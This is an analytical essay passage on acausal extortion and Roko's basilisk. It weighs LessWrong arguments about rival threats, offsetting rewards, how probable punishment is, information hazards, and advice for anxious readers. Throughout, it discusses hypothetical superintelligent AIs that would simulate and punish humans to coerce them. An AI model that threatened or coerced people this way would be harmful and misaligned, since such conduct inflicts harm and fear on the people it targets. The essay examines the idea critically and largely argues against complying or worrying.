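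The author considers two answers. The first is that a norm against harming anybody is simpler than one that protects only advanced minds, so it is more likely to be widely accepted. The author replies that simplicity is not the only thing that determines which norms agents adopt, and the way humans treat animals supports this. The second is that a superintelligence would hesitate to exclude weaker minds from the norm because something more advanced might consider it a weaker mind too. The author thinks it might be confident enough of its own position not to worry. But it would have to be confident about agents it had never encountered, and even a small risk of retaliation could outweigh the modest gain from threatening a human.

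AIs that cared about humans could also enforce the norm on their behalf, much as people pass laws against cruelty to animals, which cannot ask for such laws themselves. The April 2026 post grants that an AI might not torture humans if doing so put even a millionth of its territory at risk from such a defender. But it adds that hostile AIs might greatly outnumber friendly ones and join forces to defeat them, or that the AIs might be too far apart to attack each other. AIs that far apart could still make acausal agreements, so distance weakens this protection without removing it.

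The objection about weaker beings is also hard to reconcile with the post's own account of extortion. According to the post, an acausal norm is as simple to understand as the short argument that a target has to follow. If humans understand enough to respond to a threat, they may also understand enough to take part in a norm against threats. If they understand too little for either, threatening them achieves nothing. This does not guarantee their safety, because an AI could still choose to exploit beings it could bargain with. But human ignorance is then a reason for a threatener to expect little from threatening humans, as well as a reason for humans to fear exclusion from the norms, as the post argues.

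## Whether the objection removes the danger or only the reason to comply

In November 2022, the person who started the LessWrong discussion of acausal extortion accepted that the many-gods objection defeats any particular demand, but found no comfort in it, complaining that it "just concludes that you will be tortured no matter what you do". In their example of the two aliens, the customer is free to order chocolate or vanilla because one of the aliens will punish them either way.

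A commenter on another LessWrong post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, wrote that nobody can tell which god to bet on and "you're going to lose no matter what", but offered this as a reason not to find Roko's argument compelling. The commenter was asking whether to obey, while the poster was asking how much there was to fear.

### The harm common to both options

Suppose a threat punishes refusal and a counter-threat punishes compliance, each with an expected loss of 1,000 units, and complying itself means losing 10. The target expects to lose 1,010 units by complying and 1,000 by refusing, so it should refuse, but it faces an expected loss of at least 1,000 units either way.

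If both threats were a thousand times as serious, the expected losses would be 1,000,010 and 1,000,000. The target would have a thousand times as much to fear but the same reason to refuse. The test for complying subtracts one expected punishment from the other, so it doesn't measure the amount common to both.

The poster still overstated the danger by saying that punishment was coming either way. An expected loss of 1,000 units might be a one in a million chance of losing a billion, in which case the target will almost certainly escape. The poster expected punishment because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every physically possible outcome happens on some branch of reality. But they also accepted that what matters to a person is the proportion of their futures that turn out badly, and that proportion could be tiny.

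A defender of the objection needs a further premise to show that the remaining 1,000 units are nothing to worry about. The premise could be that possible rewards offset the punishments, that agents rarely make such threats, or that the agents are too improbable to matter.

### Rewards that might offset the punishments

In the January 2026 discussion, one commenter wrote that for every basilisk "there could be as likely an angel". Suppose an angel has a weight of one in a million and would give the target a billion units whether or not the target complied. This adds an expected gain of 1,000 units to both options, so complying has a net expected loss of 10 and refusing has a net of zero.

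The reward has to be as good as the punishment is bad, and some people doubt that any reward could be that good. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the LessWrong post of April 2026, appeals to an "immense asymmetry" in its author's preferences, in which extreme suffering matters far more than extreme happiness. If the worst punishment is a loss of a billion units and the best reward is a gain of a million, the angels need a thousand times the weight of the punishers. The commenter who mentioned angels answered that torture is only finitely bad and that some things are worth enduring it for. People's preferences differ on this, so the angels may reassure only some of them.

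The target would still be in danger even if the offset were complete. It would have a one in a million chance of losing a billion units, along with an equal chance of gaining a billion. Similarly, owning a lottery ticket doesn't make a homeowner less likely to have a fire, even if the ticket's expected winnings equal the expected fire damage.

The objection also needs a reason to think angels are as probable as basilisks. Another commenter in the January 2026 discussion suggested that agents who like humans would gain something by simulating them, whereas an extortioner would rather spend its resources on something else. Pleasant simulations might then outnumber punishments. This is speculative, but it is a better argument than pointing out that an angel is possible, since a second basilisk is possible too.

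### Whether rivals would carry on threatening

Rival threats can sometimes remove the danger by making one side give up. Suppose A threatens to punish anyone who doesn't help it, and B threatens to punish anyone who does. If the threats cancel and the target refuses to help, A gains nothing and has to use resources on punishing, so it does better to drop its threat. B can keep its threat without using any resources, because nobody helps A. The target then refuses and no longer expects the 1,000 units of punishment. This requires A to respond to incentives and to foresee B's threat.

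The ice-cream aliens have less reason to stop making threats. Suppose half of customers would order each flavour without threats. If only one alien made threats, its flavour's share would rise to 60 per cent, but if both did, the shares would stay at half. Each alien gains 100 from an order of its own flavour and loses 5 for each punishment it carries out. The table gives the average payoff per customer, with the chocolate alien's first.

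| | Vanilla alien threatens | Vanilla alien does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate alien threatens | 47.5, 47.5 | 58, 40 |
| Chocolate alien does not | 40, 58 | 50, 50 |

Each alien gets more by threatening, whatever the other does. But when both threaten, each gets less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation the poster described. The threats don't change what anybody orders, yet if both aliens exist and can reach the customers, every customer suffers a punishment.

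Agents that can use prediction to make threats may also be able to use it to escape a prisoner's dilemma. If the two aliens understood each other well enough, each could stop threatening on condition that the other stopped too. Aliens that knew of each other only as vague possibilities could not rely on this. Whether opposed threats persist therefore depends on what the threateners know about one another as well as on how many there are.

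A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* gave another reason to expect few threats. An agent that believed in this kind of blackmail would worry about its own possible punishers, and would probably spend its effort placating them instead of punishing people who died long ago. The commenter noted an exception: the agent might fear punishment for failing to punish humans. But it would then face its own version of the many-gods objection, since another possible punisher might want it to leave humans alone.

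### How probable the punishment is

The January 2026 commenter who guessed that the difference between the two actions was about 1 in 10 billion listed several things that would all have to be true:

- Enough information about the person's brain survives for an AI to recreate them.
- The AI finds it worthwhile to simulate them.
- It is angry enough about what they did to punish them rather than use the simulation for something else.
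- It has a motive to punish someone who can no longer affect anything.
- No other powerful agent stops it.

The commenter did not give a probability for each condition. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 1 in 10 billion. The expected loss from a billion-unit punishment would then be a tenth of a unit.

The person who started the discussion disputed much of the list. They thought an AI could simulate people roughly, without a detailed record of anyone's brain, and that it would punish to achieve a goal, not out of anger. Removing two of the five conditions raises the probability to one in a million and brings the expected loss back to 1,000. A long list of conditions makes an outcome improbable only if the outcome depends on all of them.

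Another commenter recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether a superintelligence could push the chance of following through on a threat below about 1 in 10^24. The AI researcher Nate Soares had answered, "Flatly: yes." The commenter reasoned that the AI would know the human could not tell a real threat from a bluff. Soares may be right about the AI, but a person relying on his answer also has to allow for the chance that he is wrong, which is much higher than 1 in 10^24.

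A participant in the November 2022 discussion suggested that physical limits would prevent aliens on other quantum branches from learning about anyone on ours. The aliens would have to detect interference between the branches, which fades exponentially, and the participant thought no possible computer could decode it. In the original example, however, the alien asks a superintelligence to simulate other branches rather than observing them. The limit also would not protect anyone from a future AI on Earth.

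The poster also argued that improbable aliens should be taken seriously, because an alien on a very rare branch could compensate for its rarity by making many copies of its target. If the branch had a weight of one in a trillion and the alien made a trillion copies, there would be one copy per original on average, and a person who could not tell which they were might put the chance of being a copy at one half. This arithmetic assumes that a copy counts as much as an original and that the alien has a reason to make a trillion of them. It also leaves out copies made by anyone else, including those who simulate ordinary lives and punish nobody.

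A very low probability of punishment would protect the target even from a lone threatener, so the target could ignore the threat without imagining a rival. If the probability is not low enough to ignore, adding a rival does not make the target safer.

### Whether knowing about the threat creates it

The poster's main fear was knowing about acausal extortion at all, rather than choosing wrongly. They wrote that "the real basilisk is the concept of acausal extortion itself", because a blackmailer has no incentive to threaten someone who has never heard of the idea. This fits the general use of "basilisk" on LessWrong for any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it.

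Suppose each threatener in the earlier example would punish everyone who knows about it and fails to do what it wants, but no one else.

| | Expected punishment | Cost of complying | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hears of the threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hears of them and refuses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hears of them and complies | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

On these assumptions, learning about the threats does a hundred times as much damage as complying with one. Rivals do not cancel this out, because the counter-threatener also punishes only people who know about the threats. Only agents that punish people for remaining ignorant could balance the danger of learning, and they would have little reason to do so, since ignorant people cannot respond to a threat. If ten incompatible threateners each carried an expected loss of 1,000, a person who learned about them and refused them all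 would face an expected loss of 10,000.

These figures rest on the assumption that the threateners would punish a knowledgeable person who is certain to refuse. Bostrom's *Information hazards* (2011), which classifies the ways true information can do harm, helps show why that assumption is doubtful. Bostrom observes that ordinary blackmail cannot happen until the target learns of the threat. In the game of chicken, a driver can gain an advantage by wearing a blindfold, because a driver who cannot see the other car cannot reliably swerve at the last moment. Bostrom calls the danger in such cases a commitment hazard, meaning that information may weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action.

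He also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials blamed appendicitis. People who knew the real cause were in grave danger, and the authorities later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate.

Soviet officials wanted to keep a secret, but a future AI trying to influence people through their knowledge of it would want its threat to be known, because the threat works only on those who know about it. Acausal blackmail is therefore closer to a commitment hazard. Knowledge of the threat matters because it might lead someone to give in who would otherwise have done nothing. Someone who learns about the threat and is still certain to refuse is no more useful to the threatener than someone who has never heard of it.

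In January 2026 a commenter made a similar point, writing that acausal extortion works only to the extent that people spend a lot of time working out who might want to extort them and then commit resources to helping. The commenter admitted that this does not protect someone who is determined to become a target. The poster worried that they had already thought deeply enough to be at risk even without cooperating, but that follows only if threateners choose targets by how much they know and ignore how they are likely to respond. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* noted that understanding a decision theory, even very well, is different from implementing it. Someone can therefore follow every step of an argument for giving in and still not be disposed to give in.

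The commenter who imagined the mad gods doubted that a blackmailer would bother with anyone who knew about its rivals. If the commenter was right, learning about rival threats may even reduce the danger. Critch goes further in *Acausal normalcy*, where he says he believes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear and careful reasoning. This is his judgement and not a theorem, but he has thought about the subject a good deal and has proved some theorems relevant to whether acausal trade is feasible.

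### Whether having the thought is evidence

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises a different worry, that thinking about the basilisk may be evidence that one is already in a simulation. It compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question. On the second, powerful agents have filled the universe with simulated people who are considering it. A randomly chosen observer would be about 10,000 times as likely to have the thought if the second hypothesis were true.

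That would be strong evidence, but the resulting probability also depends on the prior. If the simulation hypothesis had a probability of 1 in a billion beforehand, the evidence would raise it to about 1 in 100,000.

The evidence supports rival hypotheses just as much. A universe full of simulated people whose makers punish them for obeying the basilisk would also make the thought nearly certain. If the threat and the counter-threat each carried an expected loss of a tenth of a unit before, each would now carry about 1,000 units. The evidence would make the target's situation look much worse without favouring either choice, so the poster's complaint is strong here.

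But the inference is questionable. The author pointed out that it supports any theory on which most observers think exactly as one does, and that it may lead to solipsism. After reading a post by Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, the author also considered a different way of counting observers. Both hypotheses contain exactly one observer who is the author, so on this view having the thought favours neither. The author did not know which way of counting was correct.

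### Which choices could reduce the common harm

Harm that a person faces whether they comply or refuse might still depend on some other choice. Someone who has read about acausal blackmail can't undo that, but can decide whether to pursue it further and whether to tell others. In January 2026, a commenter asked a poster whether they had thought in enough detail to help an extortioner target other people, and said that posting online made it easier for others to pick the poster out.

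The effect of spreading the idea depends on how new readers react. Suppose a threatener applies one rule to everyone who knows of it, and 10 out of 100 such people would comply. With the payoffs used earlier, the threatener gains 100 from each person who complies and loses 5 for each person it punishes, so the threat is worthwhile if more than 4.76 per cent comply. If another 150 people hear of the threat and all refuse, the share who comply falls to 4 per cent and the threat is no longer worthwhile. If at least 15 of the newcomers would comply, the share stays at or above 10 per cent and the threat remains at least as worthwhile as before. Nobody knows the real proportions. The distress that the idea causes some readers is easier to observe, and it is a reason for tact whether or not any threatener exists.

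A general policy of refusal may also lower the common harm, since threateners that respond to incentives have no reason to punish someone who firmly refuses. In the January 2026 discussion, one commenter said that whether acausal extortion works is "a choice you make", because acting on thoughts about it creates the incentive. That claim is too strong if some threateners would punish people regardless, but a policy of refusal at least doesn't attract new threateners.

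If the remaining harm does not depend on what the target does, the target should refuse and carry on as before. Similarly, a traveller choosing between two equally dangerous flights might as well take the cheaper one. The danger is a reason to look for a safer way to travel, but if there is none, thinking about it longer doesn't help.

Further thought is useful only if it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose a target that intends to refuse could spend a month thinking about rival threats, with a 1 in 100 chance of changing its mind. If the change would be as likely to make things worse as better, by similar amounts, the month gains nothing on average. The arguments about symmetry breakers give little reason to expect better odds. Enormous stakes increase the value of even a slight improvement in judgement, but they equally increase the harm if the extra thinking turns a firm refuser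 into someone who might give in.

### Raemon's advice to people who are frightened

In the November 2022 discussion, Raemon told the poster that he meant to write something about how to stop worrying. The result, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, appeared on 23 May 2023. It argues that either thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, in which case people shouldn't do it, or it isn't, in which case worrying is mostly a waste of time.

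The dilemma leaves out the possibility, which Raemon lists elsewhere in the post, that extortion is likely and a person could do something practical to prevent it. He thinks this is false because acausal extortion does not work on humans, but the dilemma does not establish that. He relies instead on Yudkowsky's argument about bluffing and on the difficulty of simulating an AI.

Raemon also asks readers to consider why they are thinking about the subject. They may be curious, or responding proportionately to an important question. But they may have fallen into a spiral of anxiety that no longer has much to do with the question, or have already been anxious and attached the feeling to this idea. He thinks the last two explanations are more likely for people who are distressed, although he admits it is hard for people to tell which explanation applies to them.

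He suggests sleep, exercise, eating well and time with friends. He also recommends seeing a therapist, and asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. He guesses that a condition needing treatment plays a part in more than 30 per cent of cases that last over a month. He suggests that people whose friends have been dismissive ask one of those friends to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. A commenter added that a therapist can help with anxiety about acausal trade without understanding acausal trade.

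Raemon does not claim to know what relieves the worry. He had never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, and he asked readers who had done so to describe it. In his experience, explanations rarely satisfied people, who tended to come back with a special case that nobody had addressed. One reader who had thought about the subject for about ten months found that Critch's essay, which Raemon had included partly as reassurance, made it "a bit more scary".

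None of this refutes acausal extortion. Sleep and exercise would be good advice for a frightened person whether or not the threats were real. A commenter objected that working on people's feelings is not an argument, and said that no direct argument was available because the question was still open. The commenter thought the reason to stop was that nobody could find out more with a feasible amount of effort.

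*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* treats the matter as unsettled because LessWrong users agree that the basilisk won't exist but not about why. Their disagreement doesn't necessarily weaken the conclusion, since a person can reasonably find it likely without regarding any single argument for it as conclusive. If there were four independent objections, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. The real figure would be higher because the actual objections are not independent, as several of them depend on how little humans know about superintelligences.

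Raemon does not tell people to ignore all frightening ideas. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and that people should take in that information and then do whatever seems right. He also does not oppose all study of acausal trade. He compares a distressed person who wants to work on it to someone who badly wants to text a former partner at two in the morning. Sending the text can be a good idea, he says, but probably only once the person has stopped wanting to so much.
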